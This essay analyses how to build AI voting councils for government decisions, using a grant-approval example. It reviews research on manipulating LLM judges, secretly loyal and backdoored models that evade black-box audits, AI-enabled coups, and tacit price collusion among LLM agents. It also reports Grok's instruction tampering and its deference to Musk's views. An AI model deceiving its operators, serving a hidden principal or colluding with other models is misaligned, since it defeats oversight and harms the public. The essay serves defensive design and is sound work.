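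These experiments mostly tested agents carrying out tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested AI judges, which are closer to council members. Manipulations carried over between freely downloadable judges 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the method, but only 21% to 32% of the time between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacking model trained against one leading model could also manipulate others, including GPT-6-Luna.

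Maloyan and Namiot also attacked whole committees. Their strongest method, which tries many variations and keeps the best, succeeded 73.8% of the time against the weakest single judge, 39.4% against mixed committees of three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Mixed committees resisted attack better than committees of one architecture.

Comparing the committees with the weakest judge, against which attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time, overstates their benefit, because the ministry would never use that judge alone. Attacks on Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded 42.9% of the time, about as often as those on the committee of three. The committee of five did clearly better, but perhaps only because the attacker hadn't targeted all its members. If it consisted of the five judges in the study, and attacks had succeeded against each independently at its separate rate, a majority would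 have been fooled about 66% of the time. The committee's actual rate was much lower, which suggests that the researchers tuned each text to one model and that it was only partly effective against the others. An applicant who could test drafts against all five members would probably succeed more often.

An attack that works on only some of the members gives the ministry a warning that a single model can't. A text that fools two members out of five leaves a 3–2 vote in the record, and an official who reads the file may see why the members disagreed.

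### Members that may lie to each other

Since around 1980, computer scientists have studied groups in which some members may do anything, including send conflicting messages to the others. They call this behavior a Byzantine fault, after Lamport and colleagues' story of generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors.

Suppose members A, B and C tell each other their votes instead of sending them to a central counter. B tells A "grant", but C tells A that B said "refuse". Either B told the two of them different things or C is misreporting B, and A cannot tell which. With a fourth member, A gets another report of what B said and can follow the majority of the reports.

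In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones. The proof reduces every larger case to the one with three members. If a group of 3*f* could tolerate *f* faulty members, three machines could each simulate a third of the group and so tolerate one faulty machine, which is impossible. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), also showed that 2*f* + 1 members are enough if they sign their messages, because a faulty member can then no longer invent what another member said.

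A council can avoid most of this difficulty if each member sends one sealed vote to a trusted counter. A controlled member can still vote wrongly, but it can't give different votes to different members or see the others' votes before casting its own. The council then needs only an honest majority, which means 2*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* controlled ones. Five members can tolerate two controlled ones with a trusted counter, but only one if the members must agree among themselves using unsigned messages. Tolerating two controlled members means only that they can't overturn three honest ones who agree. If the honest members split 2–1, the controlled pair decides the outcome.

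The one-third limit describes what a group can guarantee against the cleverest possible liar. An experiment tests only the liars that the researchers built, so a group may withstand more of them without contradicting the limit. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models solving school mathematics kept their consensus even when six of seven members were malicious. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is also easy to recognize, which helps an honest minority. The ministry shouldn't count on similar resilience in grant decisions.

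Models can fail to reach agreement by negotiation even when none of them is hostile. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a Qwen model tried to settle on one number, with no reason to prefer any particular number. With no hostile member, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Larger groups did worse, and so did groups of the larger model when their instructions mentioned that traitors might be present. When hostile members were added, most failures were stalemates and very few were wrong agreements. This offers limited reassurance because the hostile members were instructed to prevent agreement, whereas an outsider who wants €80,000 would have a different aim. The models were also small. Still, a sealed vote with a counter always produces a result, so the ministry need not rely on the members'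 ability to negotiate one.

### Combining scores when some are corrupt

Some councils would score applications instead of voting on them, for instance by rating the quality of the plan and the benefit to the public from 0 to 10. One absurd or manipulated score can pull the average far from the other scores, as can happen with amounts of money.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, a paper from Amazon, replace the average with the geometric median. Each member's scores form a point, with one coordinate per criterion. The geometric median is the point *z* that makes the total distance to all the members' points *y*ᵢ as small as possible:

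Geometric median = the *z* that minimizes Σ ‖*z* − *y*ᵢ‖

If the three members score the plan and the benefit at (7, 7), (8, 7) and (0, 0), the average is (5, 4.7), but the geometric median is exactly (7, 7). With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several, it can detect something that taking the median of each criterion separately would miss, which is a combination of scores that is odd only as a whole, such as a 0 and a 10 that may each be plausible but that no honest member would give together.

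The method rests on a known geometric result. If a share α of the members is far off and the rest lie within a distance *r* of the right scores, then:

Error of the geometric median ≤ *r* × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

With one corrupt member out of five, the error is at most 1.03*r*, however extreme that member's scores are. With two, it is at most 1.34*r*. The bound grows without limit as α approaches one half. Beyond one half, no method can help, because a corrupt majority can imitate an honest one. A panel of three can therefore tolerate one corrupt judge but not two. A plain majority vote has the same limit, and for yes-or-no votes the geometric median is the majority, so ROPOLL adds nothing to a council that only grants or refuses requests.

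Acharya and colleagues also extend their theory to judges that make related mistakes. The bound stays the same, but it becomes less certain that enough honest judges will be close to the right scores. They guarantee this with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(β² × effective votes), where β is a safety margin below one half. Their panels of three judges were worth 1.45 to 1.58 effective votes. At those values the formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing, although they call the guarantee non-trivial. The formula can give a positive probability only with more than four effective votes.

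The experiments are therefore the better evidence. Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three from 13 freely downloadable judges and tested them on three collections of scored answers. They then replaced up to half of the individual scores with corrupt ones. When 30% of the scores were random extremes, the typical error of one panel on one collection was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. With no corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the average. They also report a 540-fold advantage for the geometric median, but this came from corrupt scores far outside the permitted scale, which a range check would have rejected.

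The researchers simulated all the corruption by altering scores one at a time, without manipulating the judges themselves. The tests therefore don't cover a single deceptive text that moves two judges in the same direction, which would be enough to defeat the method in a panel of three.

### Separating evidence, hosting and updates

Filters are the obvious defence, but in Maloyan and Namiot's tests, three filters together still let through 42.1% of the strongest attacks. The wording of the members' instructions also matters. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a test in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The ministry can improve both, but if every member has the same filter and template, an attack that gets past them can affect the whole council. Other defences aim to stop one attack from reaching every member.

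| Route | Separate evidence | Separate hosting | Staggered updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive text in the file | Helps a lot | No help | No help |
| Poisoned training data | Little help | No help | Helps if tests reveal the fault |
| Stolen weights | Little help | Limits the theft to one member | Makes the stolen copy out of date |
| Altered weights | Little help | Helps a lot | Helps if the change came with an update |

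Giving members separate evidence protects against the route that is easiest for an outsider. In the five-member example above, manipulation through the shared route works on all the members 5% of the time, and 5.1% of attempts to manipulate the council succeed. If only two members read the applicant's own text, while the other three work from the land register, an independent cost estimate and a form with fixed fields, the shared route can reach only those two. Even if every member's total risk stays at 10%, about 1.8% of attempts on the council then succeed. The form's fields have to be limited to entries such as numbers and dates, because an applicant could put an argument in a free-text box. If a model fills in the form from the application, that model becomes a new single target, so two models from different developers should each fill it in and software should compare the results.

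A lone dissenter may have seen different evidence, as noted above, and this problem is worse when the council combines scores. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) raises it for methods such as the geometric median. If only one member had read the land register and found that the school doesn't own the building, the geometric median would give that member's score little weight. A council whose members see different evidence should therefore send a lone objection to an official if it is based on a checkable fact.

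Separate hosting means running the members at different companies, with different accounts and access keys, so that one break-in gives an attacker only one vote. Choosing different developers doesn't guarantee this, since one cloud provider may offer models from several of them. Karpathy's program, for example, reached all four of its models through one service. Separate hosting doesn't protect against a deceptive file, because every host will deliver it to its model. It also creates more places that can fail, which matters most when decisions must be unanimous.

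Keeping the list of members secret offers weaker protection. Li and colleagues found that abstracts rewritten for one reviewer model could also raise another model's scores, so an applicant doesn't need to know exactly which models will read the file.

With staggered updates, the ministry replaces one member at a time. The new version first judges a few weeks of applications without a vote, and the ministry compares its answers with those of the version it replaces. This would reveal a model that had become generally lenient, but probably not one that is lenient only when an application contains a trigger phrase. If one poisoned dataset had reached several developers, staggering would only delay when a majority of members responded to the trigger.

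Delaying an update also carries a risk, because new versions can be much harder to manipulate. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A ministry that kept the older model for an extra three months as a precaution would have been more vulnerable to these attacks during that time. It makes more sense to keep the trial period short, and to fast-track an update that fixes a known weakness in a member that already votes.

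## Deciding who appoints, instructs and runs the council

Every defence against outsiders depends on the people running the council wanting it to work. In the grant example, the ministry chooses the members, writes their instructions, assembles the files, counts the votes and pays out the money. An official who controls one of these steps can often decide a grant without tampering with any model.

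The investigation into the agency that built Diella, Albania's AI minister, shows how this could happen. In December 2025 investigators took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusations have not been proven in court.

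### Powers outside the vote

Whoever appoints the members can get a particular result even if every model is honest. Suppose four of twelve candidate models would approve a doubtful application from the minister's home town, and the other eight would refuse it. Of the 792 possible five-member councils, 120 have a majority for approval, so a council drawn at random would approve the application about 15% of the time. But an official who has tested the application on all twelve models can choose one of those 120.

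To prevent this, the national audit office could pick the test applications, and the ministry could publish its selection formula before anyone tests a candidate. Anyone with the recorded votes could then repeat the calculation. The same procedure has to cover replacements, because otherwise an official who dislikes how a member votes could replace it and call the change an update.

Changing the instructions is quicker, and it affects all five members at once. Something similar happened in May 2025, when somebody changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed the usual code review. xAI had given the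 same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, and a ministry could do the same. It could also require officials from two different offices to approve every change. The audit office could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character.

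Setting the agenda is a less obvious source of power. Suppose the fund can pay for only one of three projects. Member A ranks them school, library, clinic. B ranks them library, clinic, school, and C ranks them clinic, school, library. Majorities prefer the school to the library, the library to the clinic, and the clinic to the school. If the council compares two projects at a time, the official who sets the order chooses the winner. The school wins if the first vote is between the library and the clinic, and the clinic wins if the first vote is between the school and the library. A single ranked ballot removes this power, as long as the ministry has already decided how to pick a winner when majority preferences form a cycle like this.

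An operator can also run the same case repeatedly and keep the result they prefer, since models often vary their answers. If the council approves a weak application in one run out of ten, an operator who can try seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one approval. The first complete run should therefore be final, and the software should log every run. An operator could influence the decision just as effectively by leaving a document out of the file, so the applicant should receive a copy of what the members read.

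The vote count is the easiest power to protect, because anyone can add up five votes. Each vote could go to the ministry and the audit office at the same time, and the payment office could require matching results from both. The official who makes the payment can't create an approval but can still delay an approved payment indefinitely. It helps to set a deadline and require the official to publish the reason for missing it. Some power to stop a payment is worth keeping, however, because a human may notice an absurd or unlawful decision.

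Just dividing these powers among different people can increase the risk of corruption. Suppose each official has a 2% chance of being corrupt, and any one of five powers is enough to fix a grant. If one official holds all five, the risk that a corrupt official can fix the grant is 2%. If five officials hold one each, it rises to 9.6%, because any of them can fix the grant alone. If every use of a power needs two officials, and none of the ten officials holds more than one power, the risk falls to about 0.2%. These figures assume that the officials are independent, which they aren't if one minister can dismiss all ten.

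### Models that secretly serve someone else

Even an honest ministry may appoint a model that secretly serves someone else. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has intentionally made to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or one of the developer's own executives. Some secretly loyal models would act only when triggered, while others would look for opportunities in every conversation. A model that favoured one heating contractor whenever two bids were close would be hard to tell from an honest one.

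No leading commercial model is known to have had a secret loyalty of this kind. The closest known case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that secret loyalties need technical research because they are designed to escape the public scrutiny that might deal with open ones.

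In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small, freely downloadable models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5% of those that didn't. Auditors who could only question the models couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary ones unless they knew which politician the models favoured. When they did know, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in no more than 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked much better, but developers rarely show that data to their customers.

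Unlike these auditors, the ministry can list the people who would gain from a biased vote. It could take old applications, change only the contractor or the town, and see whether any member's approvals shift. But an official who had arranged for a member to favor the minister would leave the minister off the list, so someone outside the ministry should run the test.

### Buying from several providers

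The best-known argument for using several providers in government comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize power with AI that surpasses top human experts. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats senior insiders as the greatest concern. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive, and that generation could pass the loyalty on. If a government bought all its AI from that company, every system it used might serve the chief executive.

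Forethought therefore advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no provider could take over by subverting its own products. Systems from different developers could also monitor each other. But Forethought adds that using several vendors gives no protection if they all build on AI from one project. For example, if three arms manufacturers sell drones that run on one company's AI, that company could have compromised all of them. A council has a similar weakness if its five developers all rely on one company's model to write their training code or grade their models' answers.

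The report is more about armies than grant funds, and much of it concerns AI more capable than any that existed when it was published. The argument for several providers doesn't depend on either point, because a secretly loyal model that would control every grant if it decided alone has only one vote in a council of five.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* also recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors, and that the tools for testing a model come from someone other than its supplier. Forethought's later article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, focuses on how governments use AI after buying it. It proposes that US agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, that software report suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies, and that some military systems act only when several people authorize them.

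The article also proposes training government AI to follow the law rather than just its instructions. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024, but AI systems that replaced them might not.

But buying from several companies doesn't make them independent. In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) objects that the leading developers share training data, methods and hardware, since most depend on Nvidia chips. A single flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable several government systems at once. prue cites a precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Department of Defense required that at least two plants be able to make its critical electronic components. A similar rule for AI would cover chips and cloud providers as well as models.

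A government can deliberately put pressure on every developer in its country, whereas shared suppliers mostly cause shared failures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists the ways the US executive branch can do this. The executive branch grants export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law, decides which products agencies may buy, and in 2025 signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. It wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because companies in regulated industries learn to anticipate what the regulator wants. Five American developers could therefore all give way to the same official, even if they compete fiercely with each other.

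This affects who should test the models. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden loyalties, recommends a centre where AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. That would help against foreign attackers and rogue employees. But the Foundation for American Innovation points out that the executive branch has little reason to look for loyalties that favour itself. It wants an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

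The objection is valid, but it doesn't justify going back to one provider. Using several providers protects a council from a disloyal company, though not from a government that has power over all of them. To guard against that, no single government should have authority over the developers of three or more of the five members. This rule is hard to meet because most of the strongest models come from the United States and China. The ministry could meet part of it by running a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Nobody abroad could then alter that member or switch it off, although any loyalty from its original training would remain.

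### How to buy a committee for three cents

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a majority of a committee can cost almost nothing, so a committee is not necessarily more expensive to bribe than one person.

In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green area together, and a builder wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. Suppose each neighbour would lose the equivalent of €1,000 from the sale, which needs two of the three votes. The builder promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus €1,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

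| The other two votes | This neighbour votes no | This neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | €0 | +€0.01 |
| One yes, one no | €0 | +€0.01 (the €1,000 bribe cancels the loss) |
| Both yes | −€1,000 | −€999.99 |

Voting yes is one cent better in every row, so all three vote yes. The sale would then pass even if any one of them voted no. The builder pays three cents for a decision that costs the neighbours €3,000, whereas a sole owner would have demanded at least €1,000.

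The trick works on committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. It works only if the builder can see how everyone voted and the neighbours believe the promises. The neighbours must also care about the result but not about how they themselves voted, and they must be unable to make binding agreements with each other. The published version, Dal Bó (2007), describes the briber's ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. If the builder can pay only a flat price for each yes vote, guaranteeing the result costs €2,000, enough to compensate two neighbours in full.

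Later work suggests that flat bribes can be cheaper than that. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) assumes that each member's loss is private and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. If the maximum is €1,000, a buyer can secure the vote by offering all three members about €296 each, or €889 in total, whereas buying only two would cost €2,000. Bribing a sole owner with certainty would cost €1,000, so the committee is still slightly cheaper. The third bribe saves money because it makes each member less likely to be decisive, and so less reluctant to accept.

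AI models have no use for money and don't live next to the green area, so neither result applies directly to the council's members. The results apply somewhat better to the models' developers. A developer would find it hard to sell its model's vote on one grant, because it trains the same model for all its customers. But a government could offer favours to every developer whose model tends to side with it. Each developer might expect the others to accept, and conclude that refusing would lose it the favour without changing the council's decisions.

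Dal Bó's committee most resembles the officials who appoint, instruct and run the council. If a board of three approves new instructions by majority vote, someone who wants to change them may need to spend very little on bribes. If the vote must be unanimous, every official's vote is decisive, so the briber must fully compensate each of them. Requiring unanimity does much less harm here than it did for approving grants, because a blocked change leaves the old instructions in force. The ministry should still let any one of the three officials suspend the council, in case the old instructions prove dangerous.

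### Who answers for a decision

The people who set up a council also have to decide who takes the blame when it goes wrong. Alexander Hamilton made the difficulty of assigning blame a central objection to executives of more than one person in *The Federalist 70* (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their constitution. When several people share power, each can blame the others, and the public can't tell whom to censure or punish. A governor can always say "I was overruled by my council", whether or not it is true. Hamilton's example was New York, where the governor and a council jointly filled public offices. After scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, and the council blamed the governor's nominations.

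Hamilton also rejected the idea that power is safer in several hands. He argued that a small group can combine under a skilful leader, and that the public watches one person more closely than a committee. The councils proposed at the time had six to twelve members, which he thought few enough to conspire. He also complained that councils are slow and quarrelsome, but this matters less for models that can vote within minutes.

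Switzerland is the best counterexample to Hamilton's claim that a plural executive must be feeble. A seven-member Federal Council has governed the country since 1848. Parliament elects the members, each of whom heads a department, and the presidency rotates every year without giving its holder authority over the others. Switzerland also has a tradition of broad coalitions and frequent referendums, so its success doesn't prove that such a council would work everywhere.

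The Swiss system limits the problem of blame by dividing the work. Under Article 177 of the constitution, the council decides as a body, while individual departments prepare its decisions and carry them out. Outsiders can therefore question a minister about how a decision came about, even if they don't know who voted for it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since members are expected to defend decisions they voted against.

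An AI council needs this kind of arrangement even more, because its members can't resign in disgrace, pay damages or go to prison. The ministry can replace a model, but that punishes nobody. A minister should therefore answer publicly for the council as a whole, and named officials should answer for the powers they hold.

The stored record makes it harder to shift blame than it was in Hamilton's New York. Suppose €80,000 is paid for a building that the school turns out not to own. Without the record, everyone involved could blame the AI. If the record shows that the land-register entry was missing from the file, the official who assembled the file has to explain why. If it shows that the entry was there and three members missed it, whoever tested and appointed those members has to answer for it. If it shows that the members refused the grant and the ministry paid anyway, the people who made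 the payment are at fault.

Publishing the votes lets outsiders check this, but it also lets a briber check that members have kept their side of a bargain. Dal Bó's model shows when publication is worthwhile. Let *L* be what each of three members loses if a bad proposal passes, and *c* what a member loses if the public holds that member responsible. When votes are secret, the public can only punish the whole committee. The price of buying a majority is then:

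Price with secret votes = 2(*L* + *c*)

Price with public votes = the smaller of 2(*L* + *c*) and 3*c*

If *L* is €1,000 and *c* is €500, the committee costs €3,000 to buy when votes are secret and only €1,500 when they are public. If *c* is more than twice *L*, the price is the same either way, and public votes also show which member to remove. In a general election, voters answer to nobody, so *c* is zero and secrecy is much safer. AI developers are closer to the opposite case, because they lose almost nothing from a bad heating grant but could lose a lot if the public caught their model favouring someone.

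This supports publishing each member's votes, with two reservations. An applicant could use the votes to learn which members are easiest to persuade, so the ministry should wait until the funding round is over. Publication could also make the council worse by exposing developers to misguided public pressure. If newspapers attack a developer because its model rejects applications from popular schools, the developer may make the model more lenient.

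The members' published reasons help applicants appeal and help officials spot a misread document. But a model's written explanation may not describe what determined its vote. If a member's stated reason for refusing the school is that the contractor's quote had expired, an auditor can change the date so that the quote is valid and run the case several more times. If the member still refuses every time, the expired quote wasn't the deciding reason, and the school should get a better explanation.

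## Checking for tacit collusion among the members

A council's votes can drift from its mandate even if nobody bribes an official or edits the instructions. The members might settle on a joint course without any agreement or message between them. Economists call this tacit collusion when competing sellers do it, for instance by all keeping their prices high. Sealed votes and separate hosting can't rule it out, because the members don't need to communicate to do it.

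### Three explanations for the same wrong answer

Suppose the members also propose how much money each school should get. For school after school, all five propose €50,000, although the projects need between €30,000 and €80,000.

The simplest explanation is a shared error. If all five learned the same outdated heating prices, each would propose €50,000 even if it were the only judge. Given the error correlations that Kohli and others measured, this is usually the most likely explanation.

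The members may instead be coordinating on a focal point, an option that parties who can't communicate all choose because it stands out. If the instructions say that the ministry pays only when three amounts match, a round number is a good guess at what the others will propose. Each member might have named a better figure if asked alone.

To collude, the members would have to gain something from acting together that their mandate doesn't allow, and keep acting together for that reason. It is hard to see what a model would gain from uniform heating grants, so an auditor should consider all other explanations first. Collusion would deserve more suspicion if the vote were about replacing one of the members.

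The voting record looks the same in all three cases, so the auditor has to change something and run the applications again:

| Change | If it is a shared error | If it is a focal point | If it is collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add correct heating prices to the file | The amounts improve | The amounts may stay the same | The amounts may stay the same |
| Tell each member that it decides alone | No change | The amounts spread out | The amounts may change |
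| Remove whatever the members stand to gain | No change | No change | The joint course ends |
| Hide the members' earlier votes | No change | Little change | The joint course weakens if it relied on watching each other |

The altered cases should look like ordinary applications, since a member that recognized a test might vote differently during it.

### Matching without messages

The economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random guesses would match once in a hundred tries, but people often do better by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

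In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put twelve questions of this kind to 301 people and 16 language models, such as asking them to name a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. The people could win a dollar, but the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

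| Partners | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The "any valid answer" column shows how alike the partners are when they have no reason to match, and this likeness produces shared errors. The increase when matching earns a reward, 16 points for different models and 17 for people, shows deliberate coordination. On these figures, models are no better than people at guessing what a partner will choose, and they match more often mainly because they were already more alike.

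But the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the prompts that offered a reward included an instruction to think thoroughly. When the researchers repeated the first condition with that instruction, agreement between different models fell from 35% to 26%. Deliberate coordination therefore probably accounts for more of the 52% than the table suggests.

The number 1 made up 5.8% of the models' answers when they could name any positive number, and 78.8% when they were rewarded for matching. This increase shows coordination rather than a shared habit, because without the reward the models usually named other numbers.

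Models did worst when they had to give different answers from their partners. Their written reasoning showed that they understood the task and looked for obscure answers, but copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time. Gemma3-27B, a small Google model, matched its copy 93% of the time. Giving the models the age, occupation and education of real participants didn't reduce matches between different models. It also made little difference whether a model's instructions described its partner as an exact copy or as a person. Asking each model to list a hundred valid answers and pick one at random did help, cutting matches between different models to 3%.

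Aharon and colleagues found clearer limits to coordination. They shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, then gave the questions to more than 20 models. The models did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They failed where a good guess required common sense about numbers or a feel for what an option means to people, and tended to rely on the order of the options or on whichever option lay in the middle. Longer reasoning didn't help. One OpenAI model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level or above.

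These results suggest some easy precautions for the ministry. It shouldn't tell members that agreement has any value, and they don't need to know that other members exist. If they choose among several projects, each member should see them in a different random order, so that "the first one" isn't the same project for everybody.

GenLayer pays validators for voting with the majority. Ballestero and colleagues' models predicted each other's answers fairly well on questions that have no correct answer, so validators may be able to earn the payment by predicting the majority vote instead of working out the correct answer.

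Models' difficulty in choosing differently from one another is a problem if the ministry wants its members to examine different evidence. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the benefit of examining different evidence with a made-up labour market in which two firms' AI systems screen the same applicants, using either their CVs or their letters. If both systems read the same kind of document, 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 73% if they read different kinds. But two similar systems that can't communicate have no good way to settle which of them reads the letters. The operator can solve this by assigning a document to each member.

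### Sellers that keep prices high

Simulated markets provide the best evidence that models can collude and not just give matching answers. In each round every seller sets a price, and a seller that undercuts the others wins some of their customers. At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is higher and gives the sellers their largest combined profit.

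In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Each copy ran a shop with a production cost of $1 per item. Before every round, it received its most recent pricing plan, along with its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices from up to a hundred past rounds. It wasn't told how demand depended on price, and it couldn't send messages. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for a hundred rounds, or after a thousand rounds.

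The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Two sellers with instructions to value future profits settled at $1.80. Their written reasons often mentioned avoiding a price war. The researchers then varied the sellers, with ten runs for each variation:

| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase over competition | Increase adjusted for the number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
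| Two patient sellers | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient sellers | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient sellers | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The last column corrects the reported figures. Keppo and colleagues compared every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, that price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Five sellers therefore ended about 15% above the competitive price, not 3%, even though $1.51 is the lowest of the five final prices. The five-seller markets never settled, so collusion did become harder as sellers joined, but the 3% figure would make five models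 seem almost safe.

A short calculation explains why patience and data matter. Suppose a seller earns $20 a round while everyone's price is high, $34 in the round when it undercuts the others, and $8 a round once the others have retaliated and the market is competitive. Undercutting brings a gain *D* of $14 once, and retaliation costs the seller *G*, or $12, in every later round. If the others notice an undercut with probability ρ and then retaliate for good, keeping the price high pays only if:

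δ ≥ *D* / (*D* + ρ*G*)

Here δ is the seller's patience, the weight it gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. If the other sellers always notice a price cut, δ must be at least 0.54 to sustain the high price, and if they notice a quarter of the time, it must be at least 0.82. If they never notice, no amount of patience is enough. The same applies to council members that cast sealed votes and never see earlier ones, because none of them can tell when another has stopped colluding. This is a strong argument for sealed votes, but only against collusion that depends on the threat of retaliation.

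### Does mixing developers break up collusion?

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied which developers' models ran the four sellers in a market. The models were the cheapest from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Every seller had the same goal and could see the last twenty rounds and two short notes it had written to itself. Lee tested the four markets in which all sellers used the same model, the six with two sellers from each of two developers, and the one with a seller from each developer. Each market ran twenty times, for 200 rounds each time.

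Lee's index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly. Uniform Claude markets scored 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. The GPT sellers scored low because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers left, not because they were competing. The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the uniform markets of the same models.

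| Mixed market | Its score | Average of the uniform markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Overall, mixed markets scored 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that chance could easily explain. Markets with Gemini tended to score higher than their uniform counterparts. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00, higher than the other models' average. Prices then fell for about thirty rounds before mostly levelling off, and markets that started at high prices also levelled off at high prices. The effect in each two-developer market is uncertain, because none remains significant after correcting for testing seven markets.

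The market with all four developers, which most resembles a council, was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. This is encouraging, but all the markets that included GPT scored 0.35 or less, and only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Lee didn't test a market of three developers without GPT, so the low score may be due more to GPT's erratic pricing than to the mix of four developers.

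Lee's experiment and that of Keppo and colleagues varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. In their experiment, collusion weakened when they changed a seller's goals or the information available to it. When they changed only the size of the model, prices barely moved, and the larger model led while the smaller one followed. Lee kept goals and information equal and changed the developer, which made no reliable difference on average. Both sets of results fit the view that sellers collude when they have the same goals and can observe each other, regardless of who developed them.

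Keppo and colleagues did disrupt collusion when they paired the language model with a Q-learning program, which learns prices by trial and error and doesn't use language. The two sellers' prices never settled, and stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Language models from rival companies are much more similar to each other than to that program. A ministry that fears collusion could therefore give one vote to an ordinary scoring formula, provided the formula scores applications well enough.

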